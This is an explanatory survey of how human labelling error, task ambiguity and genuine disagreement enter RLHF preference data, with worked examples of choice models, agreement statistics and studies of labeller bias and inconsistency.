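# Human labelling error in reward data: the effects of choice-set size, task clarity and disagreeing sources

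## How do human choices become reward data, and how is error measured?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system using people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for a good result, as is usually the case for a helpful answer or a fair summary. Labellers compare, rank or rate the system's outputs. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements and scores new outputs, and the developers then train the system to produce outputs that score highly. The method depends on the labels, which are imperfect because labellers make mistakes, interpret unclear instructions differently and want different things, and a stored label does not show which of these affected it.

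### From one question to a stored label

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to several language models. Somebody asked who the president of South Africa was. The model Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source because political positions change. The labeller preferred GPT-4's answer.

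The training set includes the question, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, but not the labeller's reason for choosing. The labeller may have known that Zuma had left office, or may have found the longer answer more trustworthy. Lambert also points out in *Preference Data*, a textbook chapter on practice as of 2026, that the preferred answer need not be correct, only better than the rejected one.

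The South African question was a comparison, in which the labeller picks the best of the available options, known as the choice set. A labeller can also rank the options or rate them, scoring each output on its own. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) find that comparisons are easier to give than ratings and less prone to inconsistency, because a labeller rating an output needs a private baseline, while a comparison provides one. However, a single comparison carries little information. Ranking four answers gives a preference for each of six pairs, but it takes the labeller more effort. A 2024 study cited in the survey found significant disagreement between preferences inferred from ratings and those inferred from rankings.

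Most commercial collection now uses pairs of answers. In Lambert's account, a developer hires a data vendor, agrees detailed written instructions with it, and receives labels in weekly batches. A smaller contract, at about $500,000, might run for six weeks, and the buyer expects to throw out a larger share of the early batches than of later ones. Labellers see both answers side by side and mark their preference on a scale. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, while an eight-point scale has no tie. Developers commonly reduce the mark to a binary label before training, so "slightly better" and "much better" count the same. Much of this is hard to check from outside because, according to Lambert, no open model yet comes with fully open human preference data and a description of how its makers collected it. Lambert adds that many new teams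 use AI feedback instead of human labels.

Research projects tend to be smaller and more careful. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), Lv, Zhou and colleagues had 16 experts compare pairs of long research reports. At least three experts judged each pair, and a majority vote settled the label. The MultiPref dataset has 10,461 comparisons with four labels each, two from experts and two from crowdworkers. Ordinary training data has fewer labels per comparison, so *ResponseRank* (2025) kept a random one of MultiPref's four for training, to imitate typical RLHF collection. With one label per question, a developer can't average or compare labels, and can estimate error only on a subset that several people labelled.

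### The choice rule and the loss

To learn values from choices, a reward model needs an assumption about how the choices arise. In the standard one, each option i has a value vᵢ to the labeller, who perceives that value with some random error added and picks whichever option seems highest at the moment. If the errors follow a particular lopsided curve, the Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing option i from K options has a simple form:

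P(i) = exp(βvᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βvⱼ), where the sum runs over all K options.

This is the softmax rule, or Luce's choice rule after the psychologist Duncan Luce. It implies that adding a third option leaves the odds between the other two unchanged. With only two options, A and B, it becomes the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = σ(β(v(A) − v(B))), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The factor β measures how consistently a labeller chooses, and Kaufmann and colleagues call it the rationality coefficient. When two answers differ in value by 1, a labeller with β = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, a labeller with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time, and a labeller with β = 0 picks at random. Under this softmax rule, mistakes are most common when the answers are close in value. A flat flip rate, meaning a fixed probability that a two-way label is reversed, makes mistakes equally likely on every comparison.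 Some work combines the two. An influential 2017 paper on learning from human preferences assumed that labellers follow the softmax rule in 90% of cases and answer at random in the rest. Half of the random answers are correct by chance, so this amounts to a flip rate of 5% on top of the close-call errors.

Choices alone do not determine β. The formula contains β only as a multiplier of the values, so a labeller with β = 2 facing a gap of 1 picks the better answer 88% of the time, exactly as often as a labeller with β = 1 facing a gap of 2. Developers generally set β to 1, which shifts any difference in β into the reward scores. Noisy labellers therefore produce smaller reward gaps than consistent ones, even on the same outputs. Asking people how strongly they prefer an answer is of limited help. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) audits the strength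 labels in HelpSteer3, a preference dataset from NVIDIA. When a group of labellers all favoured the same answer, stronger preferences among them predicted that another labeller would favour it too. But a strong preference could reflect a large gap in reward or only a gap that is large relative to the noise, and the audit cannot distinguish the two.

Training works by adjusting the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices probable. To build one, developers usually start from a language model and add a final layer that outputs a single number, r, for a question together with an answer. Over n labelled pairs they minimise the loss

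L = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

Suppose an untrained model scores "Jacob Zuma" at 0.4 and the Ramaphosa answer, which the labeller chose, at 0.1. The model gives the labeller's choice a probability of 43%, so the loss on this pair is 0.85. If training moves the scores to −0.5 and 1.5, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If the labeller had clicked on the wrong side, the same calculation would have trained the model to prefer Zuma. For a choice among four options, the only change is that the loss becomes the negative logarithm of the chosen option's softmax probability.

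The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the loss. A reward of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes this as a practical weakness because a developer cannot easily set a threshold above which an answer is good enough.

### Error, ambiguity and disagreement

In a variation on the South African example, both answers name Ramaphosa correctly, but one gives only the name and the other adds advice to check a recent source. Two labellers are instructed to "choose the better answer", and they choose differently.

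One of the labellers may have made an error. She may have wanted the short answer and clicked on the wrong side, or skimmed the long one and missed that it named the same man. Her label counts as an error if she would change it when given the pair again, with time to think and a clear understanding of the task. It does not count as an error just because most labellers chose the other answer.

Or the task may be ambiguous. If the instructions don't say whether "better" means quicker to read or safer to rely on, two careful people can choose different answers without either making a mistake. Adding one sentence to the instructions ("prefer the shorter answer when both are correct") would make their labels agree.

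Genuine disagreement looks the same in the data. Suppose the instructions had asked which answer the labeller would rather receive. Both labellers understand the question, but one finds the warning useful and the other finds it tiresome, and each would repeat their own label tomorrow. A developer could force them to agree by writing a rule, but the labels would then reflect the rule instead of their preferences.

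Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, make similar distinctions after reviewing 132 publications and interviewing ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They add a case that the example leaves out, impossibility, where the item itself lacks the information a labeller would need. They keep the sources apart because retraining or removing labellers may reduce error but does not fix an unclear instruction. They cite research showing that managers often treat all low-agreement labels as errors, and respond by rejecting large numbers of labellers and refusing to pay them. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) divides the sources more coarsely, grouping slips and unclear guidelines as "noise" and treating differences of personal belief as "signal". This division is enough for deciding which disagreements to preserve, but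 it is less useful for deciding what to fix, because slips and unclear guidelines need different repairs.

There is decent evidence that all three occur in preference data. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) manually examined 100 examples of split labels from each of two datasets. Some prompts had several valid readings, and each answer followed a different one. Other splits were over formatting, taste, or which of two refusals was preferable, and some involved errors in the answers that labellers had missed or weighed differently. Ambiguity also depends partly on the instructions collectors choose to give. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) observes that many labelling protocols leave the criteria underspecified, especially with expert labellers, whom collectors are reluctant to instruct.

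Telling the cases apart takes more than one round of labels. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four labellers decided whether one sentence follows from another for 500 items and explained each label. They later judged whether each pair of label and explanation made sense, including their own. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the results under two definitions of error. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of error of other items when a label counted as wrong for departing from the consensus. They had somewhat lower odds than other items when a label counted as wrong only if the labeller who gave it later rejected it. Error also varied more between items than between labellers under the consensus definition, whereas nearly all of the variation was between labellers under the second.

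So much of what a majority vote counts as error on hard items may not be error by the labeller's own standard. The ninefold figure is probably inflated, though, because Chew and colleagues derived their marker of ambiguity from the labelling patterns themselves, which built in some link with departures from consensus. Four labellers is also a very small sample for estimating how much labellers differ.

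### Bias, variance and what averaging can do

If a labeller answered the same question many times, with no memory of her earlier answers, her answers would vary. Variance measures how much they vary, and bias is the distance between her average answer and the one that careful thought would give. Chew and colleagues divide labelling error into parts due to the item's difficulty, the labeller's stable tendencies, and momentary noise such as tiredness or distraction. Averaging over many labellers reduces the momentary noise. It also reduces the effect of personal tendencies to the extent that they point in different directions, but not the effect of a tendency that all labellers share.

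If labellers choose between two answers, each is right 83% of the time, and they err independently, a majority of three is right 92% of the time and a majority of nine 99% of the time. But if a confident tone makes the worse answer attractive, so that each labeller is right only 40% of the time, extra votes make the wrong label more likely. If the labellers still err independently, a majority of three is then right 35% of the time and a majority of nine 27%. Some questions are probably like this, since Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence that labellers favour assertive answers over factual ones because factuality is hard to judge without outside help.

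### Estimating error without an answer key

If developers had the right answers they would not need the labels, so they estimate error indirectly. Most often they measure how frequently two labellers agree. Labellers for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of 2022, agreed on 72.6% of questions, according to Kaufmann and colleagues. Take 72% for a round figure and assume that every question has a right answer, that two labellers are each right with probability p, and that their errors are independent and equally likely on every question. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

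p² + (1 − p)² = 0.72, and so p = (1 + √(2 × 0.72 − 1)) / 2 ≈ 0.83.

Each is right about 83% of the time. They are right together on 69% of the questions and wrong together on 3%.

For two equally able labellers, this figure is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, because real questions differ in difficulty. Suppose everybody gets 44% of the questions right and guesses at random on the other 56%. The agreement rate is again 72%, but each labeller is now right only 72% of the time. Shared mistakes have a similar effect. If both labellers make the same mistake on one question in ten and err independently on the rest, 72% agreement means each is right about 73% of the time. Two labellers who share every mistake agree perfectly. Genuine disagreement has the opposite effect, since if every split were a matter of taste, nobody would have made a mistake. Because 72% agreement can come from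 very different error rates, Harvey and colleagues object to treating agreement as proof that labels are correct.

A developer can instead compare labels with answers from the researchers or outside experts, often called gold labels. This catches a mistake that all the labellers share, provided the experts do not share it too. It also treats the experts' own preferences as facts. OpenAI chose its InstructGPT labellers partly for their agreement with its researchers, so the 72.6% comes from a group already selected for some similarity. The result also depends on how the comparison is scored. *Play Favorites* (2025) collected three expert ratings per item on a subset of its data and counted a labeller as accurate if the label fell between the lowest and highest of them. Accuracy for completeness was 87%, but the correlation between average labeller and average expert ratings was only 0.47,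 which suggests that the width of the accepted range partly explains the high accuracy. A majority label is an even weaker standard if it includes the vote being tested. The HelpSteer3 audit compared labels with an aggregate of those same labels, found 100% agreement at every strength of preference, and rightly drew no conclusion from it.

Asking the same person the same question twice is the closest measure of labelling error as defined, because it holds the labeller's tastes fixed. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to choose between two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same side in 68.0% of cases. By the formula above, that corresponds to a labeller who chooses her settled preference about 80% of the time. The true figure may be a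 little higher, because the scale allowed ties and a move to "about the same" presumably counted as a change. Participants repeated their choice in 73.9% of the pairs they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of those they had marked "slightly better". The choice rule predicts a difference in that direction, but with only 46 and 29 repeats it could be due to chance.

Repeating questions to check a labeller's consistency can also misjudge error. A labeller who misreads the instructions the same way each time will look reliable. If she remembers her first answer, her measured consistency will be too high, and if her preferences have changed, the change will be counted as error. Even so, surprisingly few researchers run the check. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics, in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers reported one.

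Check items are questions with an obvious answer, mixed in among the real ones. *Play Favorites* used outputs written to deserve low marks on a particular dimension, and dropped labellers who repeatedly failed to notice. Such items catch people who click without reading, but they reveal little about how labellers handle close calls, where the softmax rule predicts most errors.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, ran three of these checks together. Eight people rated how similar two texts were on a five-point scale. They gave identical texts the top score in 46 of 48 judgements. When they saw a pair again after a delay, with the order reversed, their ratings of similarity in meaning changed by at most one point in all 24 repeats. But two different people rated the same pair within one point of each other only 81.5% of the time. Inattention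 and momentary noise can hardly explain that gap. The raters apparently had stable but different ideas of what counts as similar in meaning, and the checks cannot show whether a clearer definition would have removed the difference. Preferences between answers may well be less stable than these similarity ratings.

### Correcting for chance

Two people who answer at random still agree sometimes. The usual correction takes the agreement rate a, subtracts the rate c that random answers would produce, and divides by the largest possible excess:

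chance-corrected agreement = (a − c) / (1 − c).

Agreement corrected for chance is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. If the InstructGPT labellers' 72.6% agreement is treated as a rate for two-way questions, where random answers agree half of the time, the corrected figure is (0.726 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.45.

The choice of c matters. Cohen's kappa, a common version for two labellers, calculates c from how often each labeller uses each answer, so when nearly all answers are the same, chance agreement is close to 100%. On one quality check in *PairPref* (2026), two labellers agreed 97.75% of the time, slightly less than the 97.77% expected by chance, giving a kappa of −0.010. On another check they agreed 99.25% of the time and kappa was 0.985. The first kappa was low because the labellers hardly ever met an exception and did not agree on which items were exceptions, so it does not show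 that they were careless. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, discusses how label imbalance influences reliability estimates and recommends reporting confidence intervals and the pattern of disagreements. It also helps to report the raw agreement rate alongside the chance-corrected one, as *Play Favorites* does.

Chance agreement also depends on the size of the choice set. Suppose four options have values 1, 0, 0 and 0, and labellers have β = 1. Under the softmax rule, a labeller picks the best option with probability 0.475 and each of the others with probability 0.175. Two labellers therefore make the same choice with probability 0.475² + 3 × 0.175², or about 32%. If the same options are shown as six separate pairs, the labellers agree 61% of the time on the three pairs that contain the best option and 50% of the time on the three pairs of equal options, for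 an average of about 55%. The labellers are equally consistent in both formats, but raw agreement rises from 32% to 55%. After the correction, agreement is 0.09 for the set of four (c = 25%) and 0.11 for the pairs (c = 50%).

Published results also show that raw agreement cannot be compared across choice sets of different sizes. *SocialArena* (2026) had three people label each sample with one of four labels. All three agreed on 39.18% of samples and exactly two on 52.54%, so an average pair of labellers agreed 57% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the InstructGPT labellers. After correction for random guessing among four labels, the *SocialArena* figure is 0.42, only slightly below the InstructGPT labellers' corrected 0.45. The same caution applies to OpenAI's 2019 finding that labellers and researchers picked the same one of four options less than half of the time.

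The correction has limits of its own. In the example the two corrected figures come out close partly because the best option is only slightly better than the rest. Raise its value to 3, leave everything else alone, and they separate:

| Value of the best option (the other three are 0) | Format | Raw agreement | Chance | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One choice among four | 32% | 25% | 0.09 |
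| 1 | Six pairs, averaged | 55% | 50% | 0.11 |
| 3 | One choice among four | 76% | 25% | 0.68 |
| 3 | Six pairs, averaged | 70% | 50% | 0.41 |

Half of the pairs contain two equally poor options, so even excellent labellers can only guess between them. A labeller choosing among all four options rarely has to compare the poor ones. A fairer test of whether people become less consistent with more options would show them the same options in both formats, assume the same underlying values throughout, and estimate β for each format. This would give the ratio of β between the two formats, though not its absolute size.

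## Why do people mislabel?

Labelling errors are systematic if they correlate with some feature of the answers, and random otherwise. A labeller who is swayed by a confident tone makes a systematic error, and one who accidentally clicks on the wrong side makes a random one. Both can produce the same wrong label, but buying more labels makes up only for random errors.

### Slips, fatigue and drifting criteria

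Slips are random almost by definition. In the repeat test with people's own ChatGPT queries, labellers departed from their settled preference about 20% of the time. This is a rough upper limit on the rate of slips, because it also includes close calls and changes of mind.

Some mislabelling is deliberate. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed a contractor who had rated outputs for several AI companies and who either chose at random or intentionally picked the worst output. Choosing at random between two answers adds noise by reversing half of the labels, while picking the worse one reverses nearly all of them, most reliably when the better answer is obvious. This is one anonymous contractor's account, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

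Fatigue should make slips more frequent as the work goes on. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, over about ten weeks. Chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh. With five labels to choose from, this means that two students gave the same label about 94% of the time at the start and 68% at the end. Runs of the same label also grew longer, from an average of about 1.4 to 1.5 tweets during training to 1.7 to 1.9 in the last two batches, which may be a sign that the students were labelling without much thought.

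But fatigue may not be the main reason for the decline. The students sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, yet most of the speed-up came early, while agreement was still high. Agreement depended much more on how far apart in time the three students labelled the same tweet. It was 0.98 when all three did so within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated them. The later batches overlapped with coursework deadlines and were the most spread out, so the data cannot separate the effects of tiredness and scheduling. The 0.98 also looks very high for three people working alone. Students who labelled the same tweet within a minute of each other may have been sitting together and able to talk.

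Labellers whose criteria drift over time would produce much the same pattern. A student who has grown stricter about what counts as negative will disagree with a colleague who labelled the tweet three weeks earlier, even if both read it carefully. The disagreements fit this explanation fairly well. Pairs of students split between "negative" and "neutral" 1,448 times, compared with 420 times for the next most common split, and confusion between the two grew in the later batches. If labellers drift together, perhaps because they all come to expect more from a system that keeps improving, the error is systematic. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits against drift.

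Fatigue can also cause systematic errors. A tired labeller might start to prefer whichever answer is quicker to read. Shuffling which side each answer appears on doesn't correct this preference, although it does make the errors random when an inattentive labeller keeps clicking the same side. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the more general possibility that changes in a labeller's state during the work bias the labels in a consistent direction, and that this bias carries over to the trained system.

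### Missing knowledge and rules of thumb

Labellers who cannot check an answer have to judge it by something else. In the South African example, a labeller who doesn't know that Zuma has left office can't tell which of the two names is right. If the answers looked equally plausible, she would guess, and her error would be random. Usually, though, some visible feature makes one answer look better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists two common cases: longer answers that look more helpful, and fluent wrong answers that labellers prefer for their tone. Labellers in OpenAI's 2019 experiments used another shortcut, checking summaries for copying. Because many labellers take the same shortcuts, these errors are mostly systematic.

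*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) provides a rough measurement of the effect of length. Wu trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of about 160,000 comparisons covering helpfulness and harmlessness. With the labels unaltered, the correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16, so length accounted for less than 3% of the variation in scores. Some of that is probably not error, since a longer answer is sometimes better. The figure is also an average over a whole dataset, and length may influence labellers much more on questions they find hard to judge.

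Position on the screen can strongly affect which answer people choose when they have little other basis for choosing. Wu recounts an experiment in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. The participants preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. The answers that labellers compare are not identical, so the effect on preference labels is presumably smaller.

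Even a strong preference for one side does limited harm if the software shuffles the answers. Suppose a labeller picks the right-hand answer 80% of the time when two answers are equally good. If the answers instead differ in value by 1, and β = 1, the choice rule implies that she picks the better one 92% of the time when it is on the right and 40% of the time when it is on the left. Her average is 66%, compared with 73% if she had no preference for a side. The reward model receives noisier labels but does not learn to favour a position, because position is not a property of the answer. Shuffling cannot remove the effects of length and tone, which stay with the answer wherever it appears. Developers have to address these in other ways, such as comparing answers of similar length or giving labellers the means to check facts.

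### Beliefs about the system being judged

People who judge an agent's behaviour may also be judging what they expect it to do next. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can drive along a cliff edge or take a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly and worse for one that sometimes swerves. A labeller who overrates the car's driving will prefer the cliff road, and a car trained on that preference may swerve off the cliff.

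To model this, they use a choice rule in which the labeller compares how good the actions would be if the agent went on to behave as she imagines, rather than the reward visible in each clip. They prove that if the labeller misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained agent's expected return falls by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor applied for each further step into the future. With γ = 0.9, the loss is at most ten times δ. The proof assumes that labels contain no random error and that training fits every label.

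Simulations suggest that a labeller's correct belief about the agent usually helps, but not always. Dandekar and colleagues had an agent cross a grid with two cliffs while taking random actions at a fixed rate, and generated labels from a simulated labeller whose assumed rate could differ from the true one. When the agent acted at random half of the time, labels based on the correct rate led to an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for labels based on the assumption of a perfect agent. When it acted at random 10% of the time, the correct rate led to a lower return (1.47) than the assumption of a perfect agent (3.11).

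Their experiment on people tested whether beliefs change labels. One group watched a simulated car drive safely, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all of legal driving, in which one car was faster and the other more cautious. The group that saw the crash favoured caution more than the group that saw safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we randomly pick one participant from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash is the more cautious 31 percentage points more often than the one who saw safe driving. Neither group differed detectably from the group that saw no video.

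The result rests on a heavily filtered sample. Of 259 participants, 146 passed checks that required them to strongly prefer good driving to a crash and to running a red light, and to report extreme confidence. Balancing the groups left 46 people in each, and the analysis used only their most confident answers. The result is therefore decent evidence that beliefs can change preferences, but weak evidence of how much they do so in ordinary labelling. Where labellers share a wrong belief, the error is systematic. Task ambiguity may also explain part of the shift, since a labeller can reasonably wonder whether to judge the clip or the driver. Telling labellers about the agent's known limits, as Dandekar and colleagues recommend, would help with both the wrong beliefs and the ambiguity.

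### Work handed to a chatbot

Some labels come from AI instead of the labeller. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, and two said that colleagues had lost their jobs for using AI. A contractor who admitted using AI shared an apparent termination letter. Internal instructions told reviewers to look at the overall pattern of a person's work and not to rely on automatic detectors. This evidence does not show how often labellers use AI.

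Researchers have estimated how often crowdworkers use chatbots for written work. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated that about 30% of crowdworkers used a chatbot for a summarising task when nobody told them not to. Asking them not to and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the share by about half. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed chatbot-written ones, rising to 60% among those with more than five years of experience. They also cite a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a platform for recruiting people for online studies, admitted to using a chatbot for open-ended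 questions.

These figures may not carry over to preference labels. Choosing between two short answers takes little effort, so a chatbot saves less time than it does on a summary, although it would save a lot on a pair of long research reports. Chatbot use is clearly harder to detect from clicks, because there is no text to examine. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing workers with one another instead. The developer collects a chatbot's labels for the same questions, then checks whether a worker's answers still correlate with other workers' answers after accounting for the chatbot's labels. If the worker merely copied the chatbot, no correlation should remain.

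Chatbot labels are a systematic error that can make the data look better. Suppose the labellers from before are each right 83% of the time and agree on 72% of questions, and 30% of them start copying one chatbot that is also right 83% of the time. Two copiers always agree, so the overall agreement rate rises to about 74% even though nobody has become more accurate.

### Choices people did not make

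So far we have assumed that labellers know what they chose and why. Wu tested this by adapting an older experiment on "choice blindness". In the older experiment, people picked the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. They noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of cases.

Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of short answers from HH-RLHF. After some of the choices, a new page showed the answer they had selected and asked them to justify it. On four of the 20 trials, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that labelled it as their choice. The original pair was no longer on the screen. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 objected to none of their four.

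One question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant had chosen an answer that mentioned Venus. The answer swapped in for it claimed that Lucifer is itself a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised this claim as specific and accurate, which shows how easily a person can defend an answer they didn't choose and miss a confidently stated factual error.

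The justification drew on the swapped answer, as it did here, in only 42 of the 200 cases (21%). In 69 cases (34.5%), it described the answer the participant had really chosen, although that answer was no longer visible. The other 71 justifications (35.5%), such as "good response", were too vague to trace to either answer. So in about a third of the trials, people seem to have remembered their own choice without noticing, or without mentioning, that the page contradicted it.

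The 9% figure probably underestimates how often people noticed the swap. Participants had to write explicitly that the answer was not the one they had selected, and complaining about its quality did not count. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu also used language models to code the justifications, although people checked the classification of their content.

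More importantly, the swap came after the participant had clicked, so in a normal project the stored label would have been their real choice. The experiment shows that labellers are unlikely to catch a recording error, not that 91% of labels, or even any, are wrong. It also shows that a fluent written reason is poor evidence of a considered choice, which weakens methods that use labellers' explanations to tell error from disagreement. More direct evidence on label quality is that participants in the same experiment agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs. Under a simple model of two equally accurate labellers, each would be right about 67% of the time, though differences of taste would account for part of the disagreement.

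### Preferences constructed on the spot

People can defend a choice they never made, so perhaps some of them had no preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is common in RLHF data. They draw on survey research from the 1960s onwards, in which people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers, and on experiments in which people made different decisions when the same outcome was described as "90% survival" or "10% mortality". Labellers have to answer every question, even when they have no view.

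They sort responses by how much we can learn from each about what the labeller values. The examples below come from PRISM, where a person sometimes rated the same exchange more than once on a scale up to 100.

| Kind of response | Signal | One labeller's ratings of the same exchange | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine preference | Strong, though weaker while a view is still forming | Model agrees that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63, 85 | Train on it |
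| Constructed preference | Weak, and dependent on what comes to mind | Neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model: 87, 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | None, because the measurement failed | Model repeats the user's message word for word: 47, 1 | Repair the task or screen labellers |
| Non-attitude | None, because there is no preference | Model replies to "Hello" with a routine greeting: 10, 50, 100 | Exclude or give less weight |

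The bottom three rows don't fit easily into the division between error, ambiguity and disagreement. For example, a labeller with no view about a greeting has no considered answer that her label could differ from.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where a person's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference. These counts cover only the inconsistent cases, not all labels. The classification also depends on content, since a case counts as a non-attitude rather than a constructed preference when the exchange gives nobody a reason to care. Unsurprisingly, they classed every inconsistency over generic content as a non-attitude. The cases also all involve ratings, which require a private baseline. A labeller who rates a greeting 50 on one day and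 100 on another might still choose consistently between two greetings.

More worryingly, labellers sometimes rate the same request very differently when it is reworded. In PluriHarms, a second dataset, labellers rated how harmful requests were from 0 to 100. The analysis picked out three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words, and a labeller's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person rated a request for help with overriding a reactor's safety controls at 100 and a rephrased version at 0. With only three pairs, the percentage is not a good estimate for other data, but a difference in values seems unlikely to explain a swing that large.

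The best reply, which Ghafouri and colleagues consider at some length, is that preference models already allow for this, because the choice rule doesn't require people to have fixed preferences. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of the contexts where she might meet the question, she has a weak preference for A, which a reward model can represent as a reward gap of about 1.1 with β = 1. More complex models can include a separate noise level for each labeller and each item.

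For two-way choices, this reply seems largely right about non-attitudes. A labeller with no view picks each answer about half of the time, so the model correctly learns that the gap between them is zero. She wastes the developer's money but does not mislead the reward model. The reply is weaker when an irrelevant feature, such as wording, decides the choice. If the training data contains mostly one wording, the model will treat the effect of that wording as a preference. Developers cannot detect this error by adding noise parameters unless somebody also varies the wording.

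Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more inconsistent labellers in PluriHarms rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average, and that removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may be an artefact of the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent labellers improves a reward model. Screening them out in advance would be difficult, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency.

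### Six sources in one dataset

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, tried to find out how often different causes occur together in real preference data. They used a committee of eight highly ranked reward models to pick the better answer in each HH-RLHF pair. All eight picks matched the human label on 37.1% of pairs, four to seven matched on 37.2%, one to three on 18.7%, and none on 7.1%. Most of the committee therefore disagreed with the human label on about a quarter of the data. The share was much higher for harmlessness (39%) than for helpfulness (21%).

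Three people then relabelled 40 pairs from each of these four groups and explained their decisions. Unlike the original labellers, they could answer that both responses were good or both were bad. From their notes, Yeh and colleagues identified six sources of unreliability and estimated how often each occurred in three kinds of problem case:

| Source | No model agreed, and the new majority also opposed the label | New majority found both answers bad | New labellers often disagreed |
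|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mistake in the original label | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both answers | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Wrong or irrelevant content in both answers | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Only the top row is clearly labelling error. In one case, a user asked for date ideas other than board games, and the original labeller preferred the answer that suggested board games again. Subjective questions, criteria and thresholds belong under genuine disagreement or task ambiguity. With the last two sources, labellers must choose between two bad answers, and many can only guess.

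The table allows a rough estimate of how common glaring mistakes are. If 64% of the labels that no model supported were plain mistakes, those mistakes would make up about 4.5% of the dataset. The true share in that group is somewhat lower, because the 64% covers only cases where the new labellers also rejected the original label. But there are certainly more mistakes among the labels that some models supported. The sample was also small. Yeh and colleagues at one point take the 64% to mean that most human mistakes are among the labels that no model supported, but the table cannot show this.

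Their cleaning method treats the sources differently. It reverses every label that all eight models disagreed with, removes harmlessness pairs with low agreement because both answers are often bad, and keeps most of the rest to preserve differences of taste. They trained one copy of Llama-3-8B, a small open language model, on the original data and another on the cleaned data. On 100 prompts, GPT-4o judged the answers of the model trained on cleaned data to be better or equally good 77% of the time. With three other training methods, the figure was 71% to 73%. These figures include ties, so even two identical models would score above 50%, but the models trained on cleaned data lost only 23% to 29% of the time, which still suggests a real improvement by GPT-4o's judgment.

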